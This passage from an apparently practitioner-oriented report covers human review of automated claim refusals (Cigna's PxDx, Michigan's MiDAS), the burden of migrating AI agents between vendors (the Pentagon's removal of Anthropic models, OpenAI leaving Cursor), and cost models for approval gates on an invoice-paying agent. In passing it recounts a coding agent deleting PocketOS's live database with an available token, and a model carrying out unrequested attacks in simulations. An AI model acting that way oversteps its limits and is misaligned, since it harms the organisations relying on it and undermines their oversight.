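The law also can't cover every patient. The Minnesota judge's ruling suggests that federal law would override a state statute like this one for Medicare Advantage. Those plans are subject to similar federal rules, which, according to Medscape, bar insurers from relying on an algorithm instead of the patient's individual circumstances and require a physician to review refusals on medical grounds. Those rules already applied when the inspector general found the 95% reversal rate. He recommended that Medicare's administrators address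 whatever was going wrong in the first reviews, and they neither explicitly agreed nor disagreed.

In the EU, a Cigna-style signature probably wouldn't count as a human decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Ben Green's objection, and a reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. People are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, Green wrote, because they defer to software when it is wrong and override it when it is right. Requiring their involvement then gives an agency permission to use a flawed system. When the system does harm, the employee who approved the decision takes the blame, while the officials who bought the software can point to her as a safeguard.

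Green wanted agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the proposed human oversight works in practice. He wanted the public and its representatives to then be able to examine that evidence and reject the system. He didn't conclude that agencies should let software decide alone.

Defenders of human review can reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns bad review. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight suggest what good review would need. A doctor with the patient's file, ten minutes and no quota can notice that a test was necessary. If the insurer re-examines some of her decisions and lets her stop using a faulty rule, she may also improve the system. On this view, a legal requirement for human review is a useful start, and regulators should add standards for staffing and measurement.

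Cigna's use of PxDx is the strongest support for Green's argument. A former executive told ProPublica that some colleagues thought the quick refusals might be in a legal grey area, but the legal department approved them. The doctors' signatures let the company present a list's output as a medical decision. A defender of human review could fairly answer that the doctors weren't reviewing anything in 1.2 seconds, so PxDx doesn't show that real review fails.

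Real review would have been expensive. Reviewing 300,000 refusals at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped build PxDx, said that checking low-value claims had often cost more than paying them. An insurer that had to staff the review properly would probably have gone back to paying many of these claims. A strict staffing rule would then lead the insurer to abandon a system it can't afford to supervise, which is the result Green wants.

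Only the Michigan cases that went to investigators test Green's argument, because no person even nominally reviewed the computer-only findings, and the investigated cases are ambiguous. The investigators may have cleared most of the innocent people they saw, which would count against Green's doubts about reviewers. But a rule that merely required an investigator would have let thousands of false findings continue, and they would have seemed more legitimate than the computer's. Michigan now requires staff to review every accusation of fraud. A lawyer, whose clients are not a random sample, told Bridge Michigan in 2021 that he still heard every day from people with similar problems.

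The lawsuits complicate Green's claim about legitimacy. UnitedHealth and Cigna both promised that clinicians would make the decisions, and judges let the claims proceed in large part because of those promises. A requirement for human review can therefore make a bad system look legitimate for years and later help patients challenge it, but a lawsuit is too slow to help someone who needs a nursing home bed this week.

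Green is right that the organisation using the software should have to provide the evidence. Before an insurer relies on its doctors as a safeguard, it should be able to show how long they spend on each refusal, how often they overrule the software and how many mistakes a second clinician finds in a random sample. Until it can, it should stop issuing refusals based on the software. It would pay claims for low-value tests that patients have already had. For the nerve test, this would have cost Cigna an estimated $2.4 million a year. Patients in nursing facilities would keep their coverage until a doctor had read their file.

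## Moving the work to another model or vendor

An insurer that has stopped its software from refusing claims will probably want to replace it with a better system. Migration can remove errors that a reviewer would miss, but it usually takes weeks or months, and the old system keeps acting during that time unless someone stops it.

### What a new model or vendor changes

A new model makes different mistakes, and a different version of the same model can too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude and found that it refused some prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) attributes the refusals to the agency's lack of access to Claude Gov, a version for government users. Anthropic then worked with its partners and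 the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work.

A move can also change the platform's controls. According to the same order, the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't see, and it can't stop anything. An organisation that moved from the commercial version to Claude Gov would lose the automatic intervention, but an inventory entry that listed only "Claude" would still look correct.

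A new platform may also keep better or worse logs. If the manufacturer's new platform recorded each payment but not the instructions the agent was following, nobody could repeat last year's triage. The contract changes too, and a new vendor might promise longer notice of changes or drop limits on what customers may do. Anthropic's military customers had agreed not to use Claude for certain purposes, but the company had no technical means of enforcing this. A customer who moves to a vendor without such a clause is no longer bound by that promise, though the software can do as much as before.

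Permissions usually carry over to the new model unless someone redesigns them. If PocketOS had switched to another model before its agent deleted the live database, the token that allowed the deletion would still have been in the same file. If the manufacturer switched models, its payments would still become final at 16:00, and its clerk would still have 300 invoices a day.

Better software can make the clerk less effective. Suppose the old agent prepares 12 wrong payments a month and she catches half, so six go out. The new agent prepares only four, but because she now sees a mistake only about once a week, she pays less attention and catches one. Three still go out, so the company's losses fall by only half even though the agent makes two-thirds fewer errors.

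A newer model isn't always safer for a particular job. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested before release with its cyber safeguards off, carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Processing invoices is a very different task, so the manufacturer can't use that result to choose a model, but it can't choose by release date either. Changing models also won't fix a fault in the workflow, as in the case where approval steps ignored the reviewer's answer.

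### The order to remove Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because of a contract dispute, not poor oversight. The case therefore shows the burden of migrating, but not whether migrating makes a workflow safer.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated surveillance with AI. The department objected to a supplier having a veto over military decisions, and later argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to alter its models.

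On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems.

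Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Her decisions left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

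The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September by two votes to one. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a company that trains restrictions into its product "manipulates" it, whatever the motive. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

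A Pentagon spokesperson said in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

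### What agencies had to find, replace and retest

Agencies could cut off staff access to Claude within hours. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Finding the work that depended on the model took longer. After announcing that it would disable Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency whose inventory lists what depends on each model can identify the affected work before such an order arrives.

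Contractors had a harder time finding where they used Anthropic's products. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that they had 180 days to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. Their software might, for example, include open-source code that came from Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for indirect uses as well as direct ones. If a subcontractor's help desk software calls Claude, the contractor has no Anthropic bill or login of its own that would reveal it.

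*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, which military users rely on for intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Code written with Claude can run without it, but a prompt refined for one model may work badly with another, so staff have to test each one again. An IT contractor also complained that Grok, xAI's rival model, often answered the same query inconsistently. That is the opinion of one user who preferred Claude, but inconsistency would matter for the invoice agent. If the agent pays an invoice on Monday but would have held the same invoice on Tuesday, auditors can't easily tell which rule it follows.

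For some tasks, the Pentagon had no immediate replacement. One official said staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. This was slower, and it was possible only because staff still knew how to do it.

Retesting was likely to be the slowest part of the move. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Military Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. According to the California court's order, cloud providers and the Pentagon test new Claude models by giving them prompts that imitate real tasks, then comparing their answers with baselines and with people's answers.

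The Pentagon nevertheless said it had finished after about seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have moved work to models it had already certified. It may also have given up some of the work, since removing Claude doesn't prove that another model has taken over all its tasks. Seven months was still longer than the 180 days planned. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on 11 September, ten days after the limit, the department still expected to need until October to move its classified work. Exemptions may have covered some of the delay. An internal memo allowed them in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" where a critical mission had no viable alternative, provided the unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk.

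The same memo prioritised removing Anthropic's products from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. This order makes sense if the model is dangerous, because errors in those systems could do the most harm. But faults in the new model could also do the most harm there, so these first replacements need the most testing.

Judge Lin's injunction came four weeks after Trump's order and allowed civilian agencies to use Claude again. Some military users were preparing to return to it if the dispute ended. An agency that had blocked access but kept its prompts and settings could restore a workflow quickly, while one that had deleted them would have to rebuild it.

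Other vendors' customers may face the same problem. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) reports that federal supply chain restrictions also affected the Chinese company DeepSeek in December.

### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor

A vendor can also force a migration by withdrawing its model. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS incident. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. It said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms.

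Under its contract with Cursor, OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. The 76 days between the announcement and the shutoff were the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI also decided not to give Cursor any future models, so customers who expected to move to OpenAI's next model had to change their plans at once.

Cursor chief executive Michael Truell wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic and that the companies were talking. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. It is unclear whether the talks changed anything before 12 November.

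The 5% suggests that Cursor could manage without OpenAI's models, but a customer may rely on them for its most important workflow. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* describes most of the options such customers had. The table compares the options for a company that uses a coding agent in Cursor.

| Option | What stays the same | What changes and needs a check |
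|---|---|---|
| Choose another company's model in Cursor | Cursor's settings, the agent's tools and any tokens it can reach | The model's behaviour |
| Connect Cursor to the company's own OpenAI account | The tool and, if still on offer, the model | The contract, the bill and who can see the logs |
| Reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure or Amazon Bedrock | The tool and, if the cloud service offers it, the model | The contract, the logs and the date on which the model retires |
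| Use OpenAI's own extension alongside Cursor | The model, if still on offer | The tool, including its approval settings |

Choosing another model takes the least effort, because the user only has to pick a different name from a menu, but it is also the option most likely to change how the agent behaves. The same model can keep doing the work through the company's own account or a cloud service, but somebody has to negotiate a contract and set up access.

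Cursor's customers had no say in the clause that allowed OpenAI to leave, because it was in a contract between Cursor and OpenAI. The manufacturer is in the same position if its invoice agent runs on a model that its software vendor rents. It should ask the vendor which model that is, how much notice the vendor would get before losing access to it, and which replacement the vendor has tested.

### When a provider retires a model

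Providers also routinely retire old models. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, has promised at least six months. These policies can change, so a customer should write the notice period it needs into its contract.

Sixty days is a short time to move a payment agent to a new model. If the manufacturer needs two weeks to prepare its tests, four weeks to run the old and new models side by side and two weeks to switch over, it has used 56 days. The old model is gone four days later, so the manufacturer cannot go back if the new one fails at the end of the month. It would then need a second model that it had already tested, or staff who could pay invoices by hand.

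Some services let customers request a model by a general name and automatically switch them to its latest version. That avoids a sudden shutdown, but the agent's behaviour may change on a day when nobody is checking it. For high-risk work, the manufacturer should request a fixed version and choose when to change it.

### How to carry out a migration

Suppose the manufacturer decides to replace the model behind its invoice agent because the agent keeps missing changed bank details. On the first day, the manufacturer should pause the old agent or require human approval for its payments. It should then record everything the new agent will need, including the prompts, settings, tools and permissions in each system.

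Odd instructions in the prompt deserve attention, because somebody probably added a rule like "never treat a credit note as an invoice" after a mistake. The clerk may know of other weaknesses that nobody wrote down. The company should also export the old logs before it closes the account.

The new agent should get its own login with only the permissions it needs, because copying the old agent's login would also copy any excessive permissions.

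The company next needs a set of test invoices that includes both the old agent's past failures and difficult invoices it handled correctly. Almost any new model would look better on the failures alone, because the old agent got all of them wrong. Suppose the company collects 100 failures and 300 difficult successes, and the new agent gets 80 of the failures right and 15 of the successes wrong. It has corrected 80 errors and introduced 15, which looks like a clear improvement.

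In real work it could be much worse. Suppose the old agent gets 12 of a month's 6,000 invoices wrong and correctly handles 600 difficult ones. At the rates in the test, the new agent would correct about ten of the 12 errors but make 30 new ones, by getting 5% of the 600 wrong. If the two agents do equally well on everything else, wrong payments rise from 12 to about 32 a month. The company therefore has to weight the test results by how common each kind of invoice is. It should also consider how serious the errors are, since 30 small overpayments may do less harm than one payment to a fraudster. It should run each test several times, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

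After the tests, the new agent can read live invoices without any access to the payment run. If it disagrees with the old agent on 5% of them, someone has 15 cases a day to examine. That person shouldn't be the clerk, who already approves the old agent's payments. Both agents may also make the same mistake, such as accepting a good forgery, so the company should plant some false invoices at this stage too.

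Even if a month's parallel run on 6,000 invoices produces no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as three a month. A parallel run also can't test steps that depend on replies to the agent's own messages. If the agent normally emails a supplier with a question and acts on the reply, it can't send that email during the run, so it never gets a reply. The company needs a test environment for those steps.

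The new agent can then take over the payments in stages, with the conditions for each step written down in advance.

| Stage | New agent | Old agent | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Processes the test invoices in isolation | Behind a gate, or paused | Fewer serious errors expected than with the old agent, after weighting |
| Parallel run | Reads live invoices but can't pay | Behind a gate, or paused | Someone has explained every disagreement about payee, account or amount |
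| Small share | Pays up to €500 to 30 long-standing suppliers | Handles the other suppliers behind the gate, or stays paused | Two weeks without a wrong payment |
| Most payments | Pays all ordinary invoices; the clerk approves risky ones | Switched off but ready to restart | One full month, including the month-end rush |
| Completion | Continues within the same limits | Company cancels its login and tokens and keeps its records | |

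This careful migration takes longer than the two-week switch that a 60-day retirement notice would allow. The company should divide the work between the old and new agents by supplier. If it divided the work by date and a supplier sent a reminder for an invoice, the old agent could pay the invoice and the new one could pay the reminder. The payment software should also refuse a second payment for the same invoice number, whichever agent requests it.

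During the small-share stage, someone should also test switching back to the old agent by returning a few suppliers to it and checking that it doesn't repeat payments the new agent has made. Without this test, a company that has kept the old agent's prompts but not its record of paid invoices could make a day of duplicate payments when it tries to recover.

For the recruitment tool, the manufacturer would also have to check whether a new model ended the tool's grace period under the AI Act.

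### The old system in the meantime

Choosing a better model doesn't reduce the risk from payments the old agent sends before the switch. During the two months of testing, parallel running and switching over, the old agent could send up to 12,000 payments without adequate review if the company took no other measures.

The Pentagon faced a harder version of this conflict. It had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet according to sources cited by Military Times it continued to use Claude, which had supported American operations in the conflict with Iran. If officials believed that Anthropic might sabotage the model, they had a strong reason to restrict it at once. The department might answer that stopping suddenly in wartime would have been more dangerous. An organisation that makes that argument should be able to name what it has done to limit the old system's risk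 until the replacement is ready.

The manufacturer has less excuse for keeping its old agent running, because staff can pay invoices by hand. It should pause the agent rather than have the clerk approve its payments, unless she has caught enough planted invoices at the workload she will have. A pause also improves the parallel run, because the company can compare the new agent's proposals with decisions made by staff, who are a better benchmark than an agent it has decided to replace. However, those staff will have to pay 300 invoices a day, perhaps for two months, and will make some mistakes.

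When a migration runs late, the temporary gate on the old agent stays in place longer, and managers who have put up with slow payments for two months will want to remove it. The company should decide at the start who may do that and what evidence they need, because a delay in the migration doesn't show that the old agent has improved.

### Rules on exit and switching

Several laws and policies make it easier to leave a vendor. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which accompanies the memo on high-impact AI, tells US federal agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor. For example, they can require vendors to let them move their data and models elsewhere and to pass on their knowledge. When a contract ends, agencies should work with the vendor to keep access to the data and other products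 of the work. The memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so it wouldn't have helped with the Pentagon's classified work. Such terms also do little to speed up testing the replacement, which is the slowest part of a migration.

Since September 2025, the EU Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*) has given customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch providers. A provider can't require more than two months' notice, and must normally complete the switch within 30 days after the notice period while keeping the service running. If that is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and can take up to seven months. The customer then gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

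An invoice agent that the manufacturer rents as an online service would probably fall under these rules. The manufacturer could take its invoices, its logs and probably the prompts it wrote, but not the vendor's model or trade secrets. The customer's right to switch helps it leave a vendor but doesn't oblige a model's provider to keep supplying the model, so it would be little use to a European company whose coding tool had lost OpenAI's models.

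Financial firms have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, which has applied since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, a bank or insurer must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan has to identify alternatives and show how the firm would move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. The contract must also provide for an adequate transition period, during which the old provider continues the service.

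DORA doesn't cover the manufacturer, but its approach suits a payment agent better than the Data Act's because it makes firms prepare to leave a vendor before they want to. A simple test would be to switch the agent off for a day and see whether staff can pay that day's urgent invoices by hand. This would show whether anyone still has access to the bank's website and knows which suppliers can't wait.

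In its next contract, the manufacturer should ask for six months' notice before the vendor retires or replaces the model. It should ask for the same notice, as far as the vendor can guarantee it, if the vendor loses access to the model. It should also ask for its logs in a format that other software can read, and for help during the parallel run. A small customer may not get all of this. If the vendor offers only 60 days' notice, the manufacturer should keep a second model tested and ready, or limit the agent to work that its staff can take back within that time.

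## One payment agent, with the options compared in numbers

Migrating takes months, reviewers cost money every day, and staff who pay invoices by hand make mistakes too. A company can compare these options by estimating the monthly cost of each, including the losses it fails to prevent.

An invented wholesaler, larger than the manufacturer, has an agent that releases 10,000 payments a month without adequate review. Of these, 40 are wrong, and the company loses an average of €5,000 on each after trying to recover the money. The expected loss is €200,000 a month, or €20 per payment. Staff time costs €50 an hour, so a minute of review costs about 83 cents. All the figures in this example are assumptions except one catch rate, which comes from an experiment.

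### Relabelling, demotion and approval

Relabelling alone leaves the loss at €200,000.

If the agent is demoted to drafting, clerks check each draft and enter the payment themselves. At three minutes a payment, this takes 500 hours and costs €25,000. The clerks have to prevent 12.5% of the losses to cover that cost.

A gate on every payment costs about €8,300 if each check takes one minute. If the clerks catch 13.6%, as the software testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the gate avoids €27,200 in losses. That experiment tested a different task, so the 13.6% is only a placeholder until the wholesaler has tested its own clerks. At the same catch rate, demotion would barely pay for itself, although clerks who spend three minutes on a payment may notice more.

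The wholesaler could instead require human approval for only the 500 riskiest payments. Reviewing them at six minutes each would cost €2,500. If these payments account for 70% of the loss and the clerks catch 60% of that, they would prevent €84,000 in losses.

### Pausing the agent

During a pause, staff pay the invoices by hand. If each takes six minutes, the work adds up to 1,000 hours and €50,000 a month. If staff make half as many costly errors as the agent, the company still loses €100,000 a month to errors. If 5% of payments go out late and each costs €40 in fees and phone calls, that adds another €20,000. The pause then costs €170,000 a month.

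The wholesaler would need about seven full-time employees for this work and may not have them. If nobody takes over, a one-day pause stops about two wrong payments and delays 500, most of which may not be due yet. After two weeks, 5,000 suppliers are waiting. A €40 charge also doesn't measure the harm to a small supplier that can't pay its own staff.

### Holding periods in practice

Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks have held some customers' payments for 24 hours. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the rule covers accounts with at least 50,000 Singapore dollars. If a digital payment brings the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank holds or rejects that payment and any that follow. The bank tells the customer immediately and releases a held payment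 after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it. Customers can get an urgent payment released sooner by verifying it with the bank. Regular standing payments are exempt.

British payment providers need a specific reason to delay a payment. FIN.'s *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) describes rules that let them take up to three extra days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but only for as long as they need to decide whether to pay.

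The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed a one-hour delay for many transfers of 10,000 rupees (roughly €100) or more. Payments above that amount made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of their value. This supports choosing which payments to delay by size, although the figures don't show how many honest payments would be held up. Customers could exempt payees they trust, but the central bank warns that fraudsters might persuade them to exempt a payee. For the same reason, the wholesaler's agent should not be able to add a supplier to a list of exempt payees.

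These delays give a deceived customer time to realise what has happened. When an agent makes the payment, the company has to arrange for someone else to check it during the delay. For example, the payment software could message the supplier's long-standing contact and the employee who ordered the goods.

Suppose the wholesaler holds its 500 riskiest payments for 24 hours and these messages expose a quarter of the losses, or €35,000. Staff spend ten hours on the replies, which costs €500, and 25 late payments cost another €1,000, so the hold saves €33,500. Holding all 10,000 payments on the same terms would avoid €50,000 in losses but cost €30,000, so it would save €20,000.

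If the wholesaler combines the hold with the selective gate, €56,000 of losses get past the clerks and the messages expose a quarter of that, or €14,000. This assumes the two checks work independently, but a fraudster who has taken over the supplier's mailbox could fool both.

| Option | Remaining loss per month | Staff and delay costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling alone | €200,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
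| Demotion to drafting, 13.6% caught | €172,800 | €25,000 | €197,800 |
| Gate on every payment, 13.6% caught | €172,800 | €8,300 | €181,100 |
| Pause | €100,000 | €70,000 | €170,000 |
| 24-hour hold on the riskiest 500 | €165,000 | €1,500 | €166,500 |
| Gate on the riskiest 500, 60% caught | €116,000 | €2,500 | €118,500 |
| Gate and hold on the riskiest 500 | €102,000 | €4,000 | €106,000 |

On these assumptions, only the controls aimed at the riskiest payments cost less than pausing. The hold alone costs €3,500 less than the pause, which is too small a difference to rely on when every input is a guess. Demotion would cost less than the pause if the clerks caught more than 27.5%. The table leaves out good payments that clerks wrongly stop, but ten of those a month at €40 each would add only €400.

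### Why reviewing everything adds little

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a condition for when reviewing an item is cheaper than accepting it without review. Let *q* be the probability that the item is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of review and *r* the probability that the item is still wrong after review. Review is cheaper if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. For the wholesaler, the error rate times the share of errors that review catches times the loss per error must exceed the cost of a review.

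Each of the 500 riskiest payments carries an expected loss of €280. A six-minute review costs €5 and avoids €168 of that loss. The other 9,500 payments carry an expected loss of €6.32 each, so a one-minute review with a 13.6% catch rate avoids 86 cents and costs 83 cents. Reviewing all 9,500 as well would save about €240 a month after review costs. If the extra work lowered the clerks' catch rate on the risky payments from 60% to 59%, expected losses would rise by €1,400 a month.

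*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes approval fatigue in its model of an approval gate, so the best threshold for sending reviewers an action depends on how many they have already received. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a company with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that extra reviews have diminishing returns.

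Some simpler rules would lead the wholesaler to a bad decision. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) recommends escalating an action whenever that costs less than the expected loss from getting it wrong. Even the safer 9,500 payments meet that test on average, since escalating one costs 83 cents and the expected loss is €6.32. But the rule leaves out errors that the reviewer misses, so it only works if reviewers catch nearly all of them.

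### Adding migration

This example assumes that moving to another model costs €150,000, takes four months and halves the errors. If the old agent keeps running without interim controls, the company loses €800,000 during those months. With the selective gate, it loses €464,000 and spends €10,000 on review. The next table compares plans over a year and includes the cost of review.

| Plan | Months 1–4 | Migration | Months 5–12 | Year |
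|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | €800,000 | – | €1,600,000 | €2,400,000 |
| Pause all year | €680,000 | – | €1,360,000 | €2,040,000 |
| Migrate with no interim control | €800,000 | €150,000 | €800,000 | €1,750,000 |
| Selective gate until the switch, then none | €474,000 | €150,000 | €800,000 | €1,424,000 |
| Selective gate, no migration | €474,000 | – | €948,000 | €1,422,000 |
| Migrate and keep the selective gate | €474,000 | €150,000 | €484,000 | €1,108,000 |

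A wholesaler that removes the approval gate when the new model arrives does no better in the first year than one that never migrates, because the new agent still loses €100,000 a month. Keeping the gate for the remaining eight months saves €316,000.

The savings from the two remedies overlap. Migration saves €100,000 a month without the gate but only €58,000 with it, because the clerks would have caught some of the errors anyway. Like the manufacturer's clerk, they may also pay less attention after the migration, when errors are rarer. In visual search experiments, people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare.

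*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model as the reviewer and told it the error rate. In 96% of reviews, the model checked either none or all of the nine lines, and it switched from one to the other at an error rate between 2% and 5%. This is a warning for a company that plans to have software do the checking, but it isn't evidence about clerks, because the model was weighing costs stated in its prompt. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 30% after the migration, the combined plan would cost €1,276,000 in the first year, still less than the gate without migration.

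A new model's errors can also be harder to pick out for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 payments a month, that difference would mean 960 more reviews. The wholesaler should therefore retest its rule for picking the riskiest 500 payments against the new model's errors.

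### When the ranking changes

The table shows how far each estimate can move, with the others fixed, before a different option becomes cheaper.

| Estimate | Assumed value | Changes the ranking at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on the riskiest 500 | 60% | Below 23% | Pausing beats the selective gate |
| Share of the loss in those 500 | 70% | Below 27% | Pausing beats the selective gate |
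| Agent's wrong payments per month | 40 | 58 or more | Pausing beats the selective gate |
| Agent's wrong payments per month | 40 | 33 or fewer | Leaving the agent alone beats pausing |
| Agent's wrong payments per month | 40 | 12 or fewer | A gate on every payment no longer pays for itself |
| Staff's wrong payments during a pause | 20 | 9 or fewer | Pausing beats the selective gate |
| Migration time without a gate | 4 months | Under about 3 weeks | Migration alone beats the selective gate in the first year |
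| Migration time with the gate | 4 months | Over about 9 months | Migration doesn't recover its cost in the first year |

The 60% catch rate is probably the most doubtful of these estimates. If the clerks caught only 13.6% of the losses in the riskiest 500 payments, the selective gate would cost about €183,500 a month, slightly more than the gate on everything. Its advantage therefore depends on clerks catching a much larger share of losses when they have fewer payments to check and more time for each.

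Peer review of scientific papers suggests a lower catch rate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two trials. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and in the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training helped only modestly. A paper is much harder to check than a payment, but at a catch rate of 30% the selective gate would cost €160,500, only slightly better than pausing.

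The count of wrong payments may be too low, because it includes only the errors that someone noticed. If suppliers and auditors find only half of them, the agent makes 80 wrong payments a month. The selective gate then costs €234,500, while the pause still costs €170,000. A company that doesn't trust its own error count has a good reason to pause the agent while it investigates.

Delays make an interim control more valuable. If the migration takes eight months instead of four, the company loses €1.6 million in the meantime without a gate and €928,000 with one.

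### What an expected cost leaves out

Forty errors with an average loss of €5,000 might be 39 that cost €1,000 each and one that costs €161,000. With a 60% catch rate, the clerks would miss the €161,000 error in four months out of ten.

Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each month that the agent sends €20 million to the wrong accounts. This adds only €20,000 to the expected monthly loss. But the chance of it happening at least once in five years is about 6%, and a wholesaler with €5 million in reserves would not survive it.

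Adding reviewers is a poor defence against such errors. Lake (2025) reports in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. Two employees missed the error, and a third noticed it 90 minutes after the payment was posted. Citigroup said that a payment of that size could not have left the bank. In 2020, however, it sent $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when it meant to pay $7.8 million in interest, and a two-year legal battle followed.

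A hard limit works even if everyone misses the error. If the wholesaler normally pays €1.5 million a day, it can ask its bank to refuse anything above a daily total of €3 million. The agent must not be able to change that limit. The limit doesn't stop the first wrong payments, but it caps the loss at €3 million a day, which the wholesaler could survive.

Losses can also grow because one error leads to others. If the agent saves a fraudster's account number in a supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the expected harm per action rise with the share of unreviewed actions. In its example of a low-stakes agent, where the basic harm is a third of the cost of review, the cheapest policy still reviews about a fifth of actions.

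Harm to people's rights is a different problem, because the organisation doing the calculation may profit from the error. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 40 claims a month, each worth €5,000. The agency saves €200,000 a month, much as Michigan's penalty fund grew while MiDAS was accusing innocent people of fraud. The agency could add the claimants' losses to the calculation, but €5,000 doesn't measure the harm to someone who is evicted as a result. Adding everything up also lets small savings on thousands of cases outweigh serious harm to a few people.

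An organisation should therefore decide which harms it won't accept before it compares costs. For example, the benefits agency could rule that no refusal takes effect until someone has read the claimant's file, then look for the cheapest way to do that. Lonkar proposes the same order for software that reads financial documents. The company sets a maximum rate for each kind of critical error before testing, and a system that exceeds any of them can't run unsupervised, even if its average performance is good.

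### A short decision sequence

Once triage has put an agent at the top of the list, the company can choose a remedy in six steps:

1. **Name an owner.** One person, such as the head of accounts payable, decides what happens to the agent and can stop it without asking anyone. The owner's bonus shouldn't depend on how many invoices the agent processes.
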